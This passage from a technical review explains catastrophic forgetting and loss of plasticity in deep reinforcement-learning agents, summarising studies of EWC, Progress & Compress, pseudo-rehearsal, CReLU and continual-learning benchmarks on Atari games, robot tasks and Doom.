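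Ashley and colleagues recommend measuring both retention and relearning in supervised learning with several tasks. For forgetting within a single reinforcement-learning task, they recommend measuring at least pairwise interference and not relying on activation overlap alone. They also advise using plain SGD and avoiding Adam where forgetting is likely. The case for pairwise interference was fairly weak because it depended on the measure's agreement with retention and relearning in the image tests. In Acrobot, RMSProp learned the values most accurately but tied for the most interference. The networks were small, and no agent chose its own actions.

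### Later tests of the recommendations

Liu and colleagues studied pairwise interference in agents that choose their own actions. They trained a variant of DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, to balance a pole on a cart and to swing up the Acrobot pendulum. The variant keeps its behaviour fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time while its value estimates change. After each update, they measured how much the squared temporal-difference error had risen on a sample of past transitions. They then compared the tenth of these fixed-behaviour periods with the most interference to the agent's largest drops from its best earlier return.

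Across 360 agents with target networks, interference and lost return were strongly correlated. A target network is a copy of the agent's network that supplies the learning targets and stays fixed for a while. Another 360 agents without target networks were generally unstable, and interference is hard to interpret in an agent that has learned almost nothing. The result supports the 2021 recommendation, though Liu and colleagues say other factors also contributed to the lost return. They did not test ordinary DQN, whose behaviour can change at every step.

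Later results give less support to the advice to prefer SGD. In *How Weight Resampling and Optimizers Shape the Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2025) trained a pretrained network on 100 new handwritten characters, one after another. After one pass, accuracy was 65.5% with SGD and 28.0% with Adam. After two more passes, Adam was ahead, at 85.8% compared with 76.7%. Each extra pass trains on every character again, so the later figures reflect relearning as well as retention.

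Results from language models also contradict the advice. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained small language models with either AdamW (a variant of Adam) or Muon (a newer optimiser), then fine-tuned them on mathematics, code or instructions. For the same amount of new learning, models forgot least when fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. SGD caused significantly more forgetting. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), fine-tuning with Muon-based methods caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW in one small language model and 2.1 times as much in another. Yet *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) reports that switching to Muon worked at least as well as two methods designed to prevent forgetting. The optimiser affects forgetting, but the best choice seems to depend on how the network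 was trained before and how long the new training lasts. None of these later comparisons used a reinforcement-learning agent.

Measuring retention and relearning together has better support. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned rules arranged in levels, were trained on data with some rules deleted, and were then retrained on the original rules. Soon after the deletion, the networks had stopped using the deleted rules but could relearn those at levels 2 to 4 faster than a randomly initialised network could. After much longer training without the rules, they relearned levels 1 to 3 more slowly than a randomly initialised network. A retention test would have shown little difference between the two stages, because the networks had stopped using the rules by the first. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) similarly distinguishes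 a loss of access to all old facts from a slower erosion of each one.

### Loss of plasticity in agents that cycle through Atari games

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training, whereas forgetting is the loss of what it has already learned. A network can suffer from either one without the other. For example, an agent that starts again with random weights for every task forgets everything but learns each task as well as the first, while a network with frozen weights forgets nothing but can't learn. *AltNet* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, so researchers usually infer the loss from performance.

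*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied both problems in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The agent played a fixed cycle of five or ten Atari games, including Alien, Atlantis, Boxing, Breakout and Centipede. It spent 20 million frames on each game before moving to the next, and kept its weights and replay buffer throughout. With ten games, 180 million frames passed before it returned to a game. The buffer held only 1 million frames, so by then it contained nothing from the previous visit. Some experiments ran for 2 billion frames, which took 50 days.

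Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to each game. In most games it then learned more slowly on each return and ended the visit with a worse policy, and in some cases it eventually stopped improving. Abbas and colleagues compared it with an idealised agent that starts from scratch at every switch. They repeated the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit to represent this agent, instead of running it separately. Rainbow fell behind the idealised agent, even though that agent forgets everything at each switch. Forgetting alone would at worst have returned Rainbow to the level of an untrained agent, so something had also damaged its ability to learn.

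Measurements inside the network supported the same conclusion. By the tenth visit to Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first visit, even though the loss had grown. In an agent that played Alien without interruption for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. The cause appeared to be inactive units. Rainbow uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. When a unit outputs zero, its incoming weights receive no gradient and stop changing. In the hidden layers near the output, fewer than 1% of units remained active.

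As a remedy, they tested the concatenated ReLU (CReLU), which replaces each output with a pair, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). One of the two is active unless x is zero. For example, an input of −3 gives 0 and 3. With this change, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance on later visits to all five games in the shorter cycle. CReLU doubles the number of outputs, which might have explained the improvement, but a version with fewer weights than the original network also kept its ability to learn. CReLU gave no general advantage to agents that trained on a single game from scratch.

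When the CReLU agent returned to a game, it still showed no retention and had to learn the game again. CReLU therefore restored plasticity without preventing forgetting, which is good evidence that the two problems are separate.

Switching between modes of the same game can also cause plasticity loss, but it doesn't always. When Rainbow cycled through ten modes of Breakout, its performance deteriorated on later visits. In Freeway, it recovered faster on each return and exceeded its earlier scores, and in Space Invaders it kept performing well in every mode but one. Abbas and colleagues averaged their main results over only five runs because of the computation required. They say the results show how such agents can fail but don't prove that they always will.

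### When an agent relearns game 1 more slowly

Suppose an agent needs 10 million frames to reach a good score in game 1. It then plays four other games, returns to game 1, and needs 16 million frames to reach the same score.

Forgetting explains why the agent has to learn the game again. But if the other games had only erased the skill and left the network as able to learn as a new one, relearning would take about 10 million frames. The other 6 million need a different explanation. The comparison with a new network matters because forgetting alone could explain a slowdown between visits. For example, if the agent had needed 6 million frames on its second visit and 9 million on its third, it might have retained less by the third.

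Loss of plasticity could account for the extra time. But if it were the only problem, the agent would resume at its old score and then struggle to improve. An agent that starts near zero and improves more slowly than one trained from scratch may well have both forgotten the task and lost plasticity, as Rainbow did.

An agent may also learn slowly because earlier training has taught it habits that make it rarely try the right actions. For example, the corridor agent with a single weight θ starts with θ = 0 and steps forward half the time. If another game has taught it to step back, so that θ = −5, it steps forward only 0.7% of the time. The average REINFORCE update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of stepping forward. For the same difference in returns, the agent therefore learns about 38 times more slowly at first, even though its network has no inactive units.

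Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, observed a similar problem in an agent that played the card game *Slay the Spire 2* through several software updates. One update weakened a card that the agent had been taking at three of every four opportunities. The agent's preference for the card halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. After the card's original rule was restored, the agent ignored it for roughly 200 million decisions. The preference began to recover only because the game occasionally placed a copy in the agent's hand, and it took 400 to 500 million decisions to return to about half its former level. The network could still learn, since after 3.5 billion decisions it adapted to a real update no more slowly than a fresh network trained to imitate it.

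A copy of the network saved at the end of the first visit to game 1 would help to separate these explanations. Researchers can measure forgetting by comparing the copy's score on game 1 with the current network's score before any retraining. They can also train the copy further on game 1. If the copy also learns slowly, the agent's learning had already slowed before it left the game.

Training a fresh network on game 1 for the same number of frames shows whether the current weights are a worse starting point than random ones. It doesn't show why, because the fresh network lacks both the inactive units and the inherited behaviour. To help separate these causes, researchers can use Wang and colleagues' comparison, in which they train a fresh network to imitate the current agent and then train both on game 1. If the imitator learns just as slowly as the agent, the inherited behaviour is probably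 the cause. If it learns much faster, the cause is probably the old weights.

Plasticity injection is another way to keep behaviour the same while renewing part of the network. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, freeze the final layers, h_old, and add two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised set:

output = h_old(x) + h_new(x) − h_copy(x)

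Only h_new trains in these layers. The two new terms cancel at first, so injection doesn't immediately change the agent's predictions. Any later improvement probably comes from the renewed ability to learn. In the Atari game Phoenix, an agent that had stopped improving doubled its final return after an injection. In Assault, injection didn't help an agent that was stuck at around 2,800 points. At that point the game starts to require an action that hadn't mattered before, so the researchers attributed the problem to exploration. But the method renews only the last two of the network's five layers, so a negative result doesn't rule out damage in the first three.

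Researchers can also remove exploration from the test by giving the network fixed data to fit. Nikishin and colleagues saved a series of policies from an agent learning the game Up'n Down and trained a network to predict the values of each policy in turn. A network that kept its weights from one policy to the next took longer and longer to fit each new set of values, while one that started with new weights each time continued to learn them.

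A probe of the hidden layers tests whether knowledge of game 1 survives in a form that the agent no longer uses. Researchers freeze the network and train a single linear layer on its hidden activations, for example to predict which action the frozen copy from the first visit would take. They should run the same probe on a randomly initialized network, because even random hidden units carry some information about the input.

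In image classifiers, such probes often show that the network retains more information about the old task than its outputs suggest. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) reports that after training on a second task, the hidden layers remained highly useful for the first, with almost no loss in the early layers. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that realigning the old and new activations restored most of the probe's accuracy. For most of the methods tested, it didn't restore all of it, so some information had probably been lost. The game-playing agent could have lost plasticity even if a probe succeeded, because the useful features could survive beneath layers that can no longer learn to use them.

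## Sequences of Atari games and what they can show

Many early experiments on forgetting in deep reinforcement learning used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs these games in an emulator so that a program can play them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, the agent sees colour images of 210 × 160 pixels, 60 times a second, and has 18 actions, which combine joystick movements with a fire button. A typical game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, and the console had 128 bytes of memory.

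Atari became the first test bed for sequences largely because agents could already learn the games one at a time. By 2015, DQN played 29 of 49 games better than a human. It started from scratch on each game but always used the same network design, so researchers could train one network on game after game without rebuilding it. Researchers had also trained single networks to play several games at once, so a failure on a sequence would probably come from the order of training, as in the parking experiment.

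### The EWC penalty

The best-known of these experiments tested EWC, the method that penalises changes to weights important for earlier tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the loss that the network minimises on a new task B after training on an old task A:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ is the full set of weights and θᵢ is one of them. L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B, and θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight for task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring on each weight that pulls it back to its old value and is stiffer for more important weights.

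The importance values are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to a small change in each weight. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Training on task A gives a probability distribution over the weights, which becomes the starting point for task B. This distribution is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*ᵢ and narrower where Fᵢ is higher.

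For example, suppose the toy model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 0), with weights (1, 0), and must now output 2 for (1, 1). Plain gradient descent raises both weights equally, to (1.5, 0.5), which changes the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.5. In this model, a weight's importance is the square of its input in the old task, which is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. EWC therefore leaves w₁ at 1 and raises w₂ to 1, which fits both examples.

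EWC does less well if the model first learns to output 1 for (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5, and then has to output 2 for (1, 0). Both weights now have an importance of 1. If λ is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, training ends at (1.25, 0.5). The output is 1.75 for the old input and 1.25 for the new one, so each is wrong by 0.75. The weights (2, −1) would fit both examples, but EWC penalizes them heavily because it adds up a separate penalty for each weight's change and ignores that the two changes cancel out for the old input.

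### Ten games in one network

For each experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten games at random from a pool of 19, all of which an ordinary DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. They used ten sets of games, with four random seeds for each set. The agent trained on one game at a time for long stretches, in random order, and returned to the same games several times. After each stretch, the researchers tested it on all ten games without letting it learn from the tests.

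The agent had to work out for itself which game it was playing. It shrank each screen to 42 × 42 pixels and kept a simple statistical model of each game, which recorded how likely each pixel was to take each value. It chose the game whose model best explained the recent screens. It also always kept one blank model, and if that model explained the screens best, the agent treated the game as new.

Recognising the game was necessary because some parts of the agent were specific to each game. The agent kept a separate replay buffer and a separate exploration schedule for each one. Each unit in the network also had its own bias b and gain g for each game, and its output before the activation function was

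(Σ W x + b) × g

All games shared the weights W. If there was one bias and one gain for every filter and unit, each game had about 2,500 parameters of its own, compared with roughly 6.6 million shared weights. These few parameters could still have a large effect on which shared features a game used, because a gain of zero switches a unit off.

The penalty began to protect a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it. At each switch, the agent estimated the importance values from 100 batches of stored experience and used the current weights as the new anchor.

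Kirkpatrick and colleagues scaled each game's score so that 0 was random play and 1 was human level, capped it at 1, and added up the scores for ten games, giving a maximum of 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1, and the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the agent learned to play several. Telling it which game it was playing, instead of having it guess, improved the total only modestly. The EWC agent still scored lower than ten separately trained DQNs would have.

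To find the reason, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, Breakout, and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights that EWC rated unimportant hurt the score less than noise spread evenly, so the ratings were useful. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to EWC, did as much damage as noise that only favoured unimportant weights. They concluded that EWC treated some weights as safe to change when they were not.

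### Progress & Compress

EWC can also slow new learning, because each game adds to the penalty. *Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks to try to avoid this. An "active column" learns the current game without any penalty and can draw on features from a "knowledge base", whose weights stay fixed in the meantime. The knowledge base then learns to imitate the active column's policy, while an EWC penalty protects what it learned from earlier games.

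They also changed the penalty so that its cost no longer grows with the number of games. Online EWC keeps only the latest weights as an anchor and one running total of importance values:

F*ₖ = γF*ₖ₋₁ + Fₖ

Fₖ is the importance calculated after game k, and γ is a number below 1 that makes older games count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a game's importance values count for 59% as much after five more games. Schwarz and colleagues also rescaled the importance values for each game. Without rescaling, games in which the agent acts almost deterministically would get more protection, because small weight changes alter such policies more.

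Progress & Compress trained agents on a sequence of six Atari games: Space Invaders, Krull, Beamrider, Hero, Stargunner and Ms. Pac-Man. The agent visited each game five times, for 50 million frames per visit and 1.5 billion frames in all, and the experiment was repeated with four seeds. The paper's method did significantly better than the other methods on several games and about as well or slightly worse on the rest.

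A separate test measured how well the agent learned a new game after training on one to five others. In the table below, 100 is the score of a network trained on the new game alone.

| Number of earlier games | Progress & Compress, active column reset each time | Fine-tuning | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 117 | 55 | 53 |
| 2 | 129 | 125 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 125 | 117 | 53 | 49 |
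| 4 | 129 | 105 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 128 | 98 | 54 | 57 |

An agent trained with EWC reached only about half the normal score on a new game, even when it had learned just one game before. The total score that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used would partly hide this loss, because it caps each game's score at human level. An agent that could have reached three times the human score but reached only one and a half times would still get the full mark of 1.

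### Pseudo-rehearsal

*Pseudo-Rehearsal* (Atkinson, McCane and colleagues, 2018) protects the network's outputs instead of its weights. The simplest way to do this is rehearsal, where the agent stores real screens from old games and practises on them while learning a new one. Pseudo-rehearsal replaces the stored screens with artificial ones from a generative network trained to imitate the old games' screens.

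A separate DQN first learns the new game. A long-term network then learns to match this DQN's Q-values on real screens from the new game, and its own earlier version's Q-values on generated screens from the old games. The loss is a weighted average of the two errors. The generative network trains on a mixture of both kinds of screens, so that it doesn't forget the old games either. Neither network grows with the number of games.

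The sequence was Road Runner, Boxing and James Bond. For each game, the new DQN trained for 20 million frames, and then the long-term network trained for another 20 million. The first game was an exception, since the DQN's weights were copied directly into the long-term network. The agent never returned to a game. Its final scores, averaged over three seeds, were close to or above those the original DQN study reported for networks trained on one game each.

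| | Road Runner | Boxing | James Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term network after all three games | 22,042 | 82 | 468 |
| Original DQN, trained on each game alone | 18,257 | 72 | 577 |
| Human expert | 7,845 | 4 | 407 |

Both versions of EWC forgot considerably more in this experiment. Atkinson and colleagues say this was because the agent couldn't revisit games, the network had no game-specific biases or gains, and it had to retain Q-values, not only a policy. To check, they ran an easier experiment in which the long-term network had to retain only the policy and trained for 5 million frames per game. Both versions of EWC then retained their performance on the old games, although this test used a single seed. EWC's poor result therefore came at least partly from the harder conditions.

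Pseudo-rehearsal had limits too. When Atkinson and colleagues added Pong, Atlantis and Qbert to the sequence, using larger networks and one seed, the agent forgot modestly if it had to retain only the policy and substantially if it had to retain Q-values. Rehearsal with real screens did not cause the same gradual loss of Q-values, so the generated screens were probably responsible. But real screens take up a lot of memory, and when they were limited to the space the generative network occupied, the agent quickly forgot Road Runner and lost about half its performance at Boxing.

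### Games that look different and share little

Atari games usually have quite different screens. The recogniser in the EWC experiment used only individual pixel values, yet it worked almost as well as the true label. An agent that moves from Boxing to Space Invaders therefore doesn't have to respond to the same input in two different ways. It can keep both policies if the network has room for them and training doesn't overwrite them. Success on an Atari sequence is good evidence that a method can store several policies in one network, but weak evidence that it would work when different tasks require different actions for the same observation.

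The screens can still activate many of the same weights. Atkinson and colleagues scored the overlap in importance values for each pair of games from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same relative importance for every weight). The overlap was 0.69 for Road Runner and Boxing, but only 0.23 for Road Runner and James Bond and 0.20 for Boxing and James Bond. When they trained on the games in reverse order, Road Runner and Boxing again had by far the highest overlap, at 0.75. Some pairs of games that look unrelated to a person may therefore interfere with each other much more than others.

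Wołczyk and colleagues object that the games have no meaningful overlap, which makes them a poor test of transfer. This is fair if transfer means reusing a skill, since learning to punch an opponent in Boxing does little to help an agent shoot aliens. But Schwarz and colleagues found that earlier games can help: fine-tuning after two games raised the score on a new one by 25%. This may come from general visual features, such as detectors for small moving objects, or from a better starting point than random weights. The benefit disappeared after five games, but it lasted when the active column started afresh each time and could still use the knowledge base. An average transfer score near zero on Atari may therefore hide a benefit that the method fails to preserve.

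The choice of games also narrows the evidence. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used only games that DQN plays at human level or better, and Atkinson and colleagues chose their first three because DQN beats humans at them by a wide margin. This makes a drop in performance easy to see, but it leaves out games in which rewards are so rare that the agent has barely learned anything before it moves on.

### Clipped rewards and a shared set of actions

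Atari games score on very different scales. Kirkpatrick and colleagues and Schwarz and colleagues both clipped rewards so that no single reward exceeded 1. An alien worth 200 points then counts the same as one worth 10. Clipping stops high-scoring games from producing much larger updates than the others, but it also removes differences in reward scale that an agent would have to handle in a less controlled sequence.

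Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *ARROW* when they trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro. Without an adjustment for each game, the agents learned poorly where rewards were small. They therefore multiplied the rewards in each game by a fixed factor, from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. They calculated each factor from agents trained on that game alone, so an agent would not have one for an unfamiliar game.

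The shared set of actions also makes games look more alike than they are. In the EWC experiment, the network had 18 outputs for every game, although many games respond to only a few distinct actions. In Freeway, the player can only move up, move down or stay still, so most of the 18 actions are redundant. An agent may switch between actions that have the same effect without losing points, so its policy can change a lot while its return stays the same. Sharing the actions also means that researchers don't have to add a new output layer for each game, as they do in some robot sequences. Atari is a stricter test in this respect, because new games can overwrite the output layer too.

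### Revisits and the cost of training

When an agent returns to a game, a good final score may mean that it remembered the game or that it relearned it. In the EWC experiment, the total scores with and without EWC began to separate when the agent returned to games that the penalty already protected, so some of EWC's advantage could come from relearning. This is harder to judge because the separate replay buffers may still have held experience from the previous visit.

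Schwarz and colleagues found that revisits can favour a method that forgets more. A lower γ weakens the protection of old games, but it also leaves the network freer to learn, and the agent can recover the old games on later visits. They chose their settings to maximise the final score after all five visits, so those settings may not have given the best retention. The result is relevant to applications in which tasks recur regularly, but is much less informative about a task that the agent may not see again for years.

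A test just before each revisit helps to separate the two effects. In one version of their sequence, Alyahya and colleagues had the agent go through the six games twice. They measured how far its score on each game fell between the end of the first visit and the start of the second, then divided the score after the second visit by the score after the first. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 after its first visit, 0.30 just before the second and 0.88 after it. Its score fell by 0.50 between visits, and the ratio is 1.10. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the agent retained anything useful because, as Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge, the first visit may have been too short and the gain may come from ordinary extra training.

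Long training times limit how often researchers can repeat these experiments. Wołczyk and colleagues estimate that a sequence of ten Atari games typically needs at least 100 million steps, or 400 million frames if the agent repeats each action for the usual four frames. Their own sequence of 20 robot tasks needs 20 million steps and takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine without a graphics processor. The Rainbow cycling study used only five runs for its main results, Schwarz and colleagues used four, and Atkinson and colleagues used three. The EWC experiment was an exception, with 40 runs and random game orders.

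Testing too few task orders can be as misleading as using too few seeds. Alyahya and colleagues trained their agents on the six games in one order and in reverse, with five seeds each. They compared DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict how a game will unfold and practises on its own predictions, with ARROW, a version of DreamerV3 that reserves half of its replay memory for a random sample of everything it has experienced. ARROW forgot far less than DreamerV3 in both orders, so the main conclusion was stable.

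Learning speed, however, depended on the order. The researchers measured it by whether a run reached 85% of the best median score that any agent achieved in that order. In the original order, DreamerV3 reached this threshold in four of five runs and ARROW in none. In the reverse order, ARROW reached it in three runs and DreamerV3 in none. Either order alone would have shown a clear winner. The threshold was also much lower in the reverse order, where the best median score was 0.81, compared with 2.01 in the original order, on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained on a single game.

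### The case for Atari

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World because they thought the field had focused too much on forgetting and too little on transfer. Their robot tasks suit that purpose because the same arm handles everyday objects in every task, and the sequence takes little enough compute to run 20 times. But the agent receives only 12 numbers, for the positions of the gripper and the objects. They acknowledge that the agent can't infer the task from these numbers, and that images would allow other kinds of transfer, for example between objects that look similar.

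Atari games provide image inputs. Their commercial designers were not trying to test theories of forgetting, so the games differ in ways that a researcher might not have thought to include. Schwarz and colleagues consider this variety a particular challenge for methods that protect old skills. Atari is therefore a reasonable test of how many very different policies a single network can hold, but a poor guide to how much an agent would forget, or gain, when it moves between closely related tasks.

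### Modes of a single game

Many Atari games have several modes, which researchers can use to build a sequence of related tasks. Malagón and colleagues used ten modes of Space Invaders. In the standard mode, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind fixed shields. Other modes make the shields move, make the aliens' bombs zigzag or fall faster, or hide the aliens for a few frames at a time. The team built another sequence from Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Its modes change the number, length and speed of the vehicles.

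Each mode took a million steps and about an hour and a half to train, so a sequence of ten took roughly 15 hours, which made it practical to run ten seeds per method. Earlier modes helped a great deal with later ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had forward transfer of 0.73 on Space Invaders and 0.64 on Freeway, compared with −0.21 on a sequence of robot tasks. But it still forgot earlier modes, and the final network performed much worse on them than the saved copies did. Related tasks can therefore make new learning much faster without protecting the old policies.

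The size of that gap is partly due to the all-or-nothing scoring, which can make a modest loss look like a complete one. Malagón and colleagues counted a mode as solved if an agent reached 90% of the average final return across all the methods they trained. In the standard mode of Space Invaders, this threshold was 341 points, and random play scores about 148. An agent that fell from 400 points to 330 would go from solved to unsolved, although it would still play far better than at random.

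An agent can tell different games apart from a single image, but not always different modes of the same game. An image from a mode with slow bombs may look exactly like one from a mode with fast bombs, so the agent needs several frames to tell them apart. Malagón and colleagues gave their agents the identity of the current mode, so their experiments don't show how well an agent would do without it.

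### Newer sequences

These sequences have become a common benchmark. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its method on Space Invaders, Freeway and robot tasks from Meta-World. Sun and colleagues also use modes of the two games, along with MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games much faster to train on. They assume that the agent knows when one task ends and the next begins, so their work still doesn't address the problem of recognizing tasks, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues tackled in 2016.

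Other recent benchmarks don't use Atari games. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) provides video-game navigation tasks that the agent learns from recorded data, without exploring for itself. Every method can train on the same data, which removes one source of variation between runs. *CRoSS* (2026) is a suite of simulated robot tasks. In one of its sequences, a DQN agent can learn each reaching task separately but gets progressively worse at them when it trains on them in turn. It forgets fastest with the smallest replay buffer.

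Researchers still use whole Atari games, sometimes alongside a set of related tasks. Alyahya and colleagues ran the same agents on their six Atari games and on six versions of the platform game CoinRun, which differed in features such as the background, colours and camera position. All the agents forgot less on CoinRun. DreamerV3, which forgot severely each time it moved to a new Atari game, also learned later versions of CoinRun faster because it had trained on earlier ones.

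## How task similarity, order and task labels change the result

The agents forgot less on versions of CoinRun than on whole Atari games. The CoinRun tasks were more alike, but the two sequences also differed in other ways. Pan and colleagues note that a benchmark fixes the order of the tasks, how often researchers test the agent, how they normalise the scores, and whether the agent can see where one task ends and the next begins. Any of these choices can change how much forgetting a study reports, even with the same learning method.

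### Continual World, CORA and COOM

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World from ten of the 50 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard to learn in a million steps. The ten include using a hammer, closing a tap and pulling out a peg. The main sequence, CW20, goes through them twice. Every task has the same input format and the same four controls for the arm, so the sequence is a better test of transfer than a set of Atari games.

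The researchers estimated how much transfer was possible by training agents on every ordered pair of tasks and measuring how far the first task sped up the second. An agent that always gained as much as it would from the most helpful earlier task alone would have a forward transfer of 0.46. Fine-tuning reached 0.20, PackNet 0.19 and EWC −0.17. PackNet and EWC almost eliminated forgetting, but they left most or all of the possible transfer unused. For fine-tuning, transfer fell from 0.32 on the first pass to 0.08 on the second, even though the tasks were the same. The protocol may be partly responsible, because it empties the replay buffer at every switch and starts each task with 10,000 random actions. When the researchers kept the buffer or let the agent explore with its current policy, transfer from a task to itself improved.

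CORA adds three environments to a sequence of six Atari games. Procgen generates new levels for each of its games, so Powers and colleagues could train agents on 200 levels and test whether they still played well on levels they had never seen. Their Atari sequence doesn't allow this test because training and testing use the same environment. The 15 navigation tasks from MiniHack share the same graphics, so they are hard to tell apart by sight. CHORES puts a robot in a simulated home and gives it a picture of the goal. One of its four sequences changes only the room, another only the type of chore, and a third only the object.

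The table shows forgetting on CORA's scale, where scores are multiplied by 10. IMPALA has no protection against forgetting, and CLEAR replays old experience.

| Method | Atari | Procgen | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| CLEAR | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| EWC | 0.7 | 2.5 | not tested |
| Online EWC | 3.9 | 2.2 | not tested |
| Progress & Compress | 4.4 | 0.8 | not tested |

EWC forgot the least on Atari and the most on Procgen, so a ranking from one sequence may not hold on another. CLEAR's low forgetting score on Procgen may be partly due to Bigfish, a game it never learned and so couldn't forget.

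IMPALA's forward transfer, measured before training on each new task, was 0.2 on Atari, 0.8 on Procgen and 4.3 on MiniHack. The MiniHack figure is partly due to the test design, in which three test environments each serve two training tasks. An agent that has learned one task in such a pair starts the other with a good score. On CHORES, CLEAR's forgetting was −1.6 when the room changed and 5.6 when the object changed. Because returns were so low and each method had only three runs, these figures are almost no evidence that changing the object causes more forgetting than changing the room.

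In *COOM* (2023), Tomilin, Fang and colleagues built task sequences from the first-person shooter Doom, with 200,000 steps per task. One type of sequence keeps the same goal, shooting enemies in a maze, and changes the wall textures, the enemies, the obstacles or the height of the player's view. The other type also changes the goal, so an agent may have to hunt enemies in one task and hide from them in another. Switching between Atari games changes appearance and goal together, whereas COOM can hold the goal fixed. In the table, each cell gives average performance first and forgetting second.

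| | Same goal, 4 tasks | New goals, 4 tasks | Same goal, 8 tasks | New goals, 8 tasks | Harder goals, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| EWC | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.76 / −0.04 | 0.65 / 0.05 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| PackNet | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.87 / 0.01 | 0.91 / −0.01 | 0.82 / −0.01 | 0.20 / 0.04 |

(The paper's formula averages performance over the whole run. However, an agent that mastered each of eight tasks instantly, and scored nothing on it beforehand, would average only 0.56 by that formula. The figures are therefore probably final scores.)

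Fine-tuned agents forgot slightly more when the goals changed than when the scenery changed in sequences of four tasks, but much less in sequences of eight. New goals therefore don't reliably cause more forgetting than new scenery, at least for agents with the separate output layers that COOM provides. Tomilin and colleagues expected harder tasks to be easier to forget, but they couldn't test this because their agents learned too little on the hardest sequence.

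### Task labels and separate output layers

Continual World and COOM both give the agent a label identifying the current task, during training and testing. The agent uses this label to select an output layer, or "head", used only for that task. Later training can change the shared layers, but not the old task's head.

Tomilin and colleagues tested this by giving agents a single head for all eight goals and supplying the task label as an extra input. Fine-tuning's performance fell from 0.44 to 0.13 and EWC's from 0.65 to 0.32. ClonEx-SAC, which stores samples from old tasks and trains the agent to imitate its earlier behaviour on them, fell only from 0.89 to 0.79. Since the agents still received the label, the loss came from sharing the output layer. These figures measure only performance, so the loss may include slower learning as well as more forgetting.

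Separate heads can also make an agent look more forgetful than it is. In CW20, each task gets a new head on the second pass. If a fine-tuned agent learns the hammer task, forgets it and then learns it again, it relearns the task through the eleventh head. The benchmark still tests the first hammer task through the first head, where Wołczyk and colleagues saw no recovery, so the forgetting score can include a task the agent has relearned.

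### When the same observation requires different actions

Labels matter most when two tasks look the same but require different behaviour. Suppose an agent always sees the same image and can go left or right. In task 1, only going left earns a reward of 1, and in task 2, only going right does. If the agent has no label and goes left with probability p, its expected return is p on task 1 and 1 − p on task 2. The two returns add up to 1, so any improvement on one task is an equal loss on the other. With a label, the agent could earn 1 on both.

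This limit applies to any policy that chooses actions from the current observation alone, whatever the network's size or training method. An agent with memory could do better by going left first and switching to right if no reward arrives, but it would then be inferring the task label from the reward.

Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, call this kind of conflict "interference", although the term more often refers to the effect of a single update. They rewarded an agent for holding a pendulum at +90° in one task and −90° in the other, switching tasks every 20,000 steps. An agent that replayed experience from both tasks learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which was wrong for both. If the penalty is the square of the error in degrees, this is a sensible compromise, because the average penalty is 8,100 at 0° (an error of 90° in each task) and 16,200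 at +90° (errors of 0° and 180°). Replay usually protects old skills, but here the buffer contained the same states and actions with contradictory rewards.

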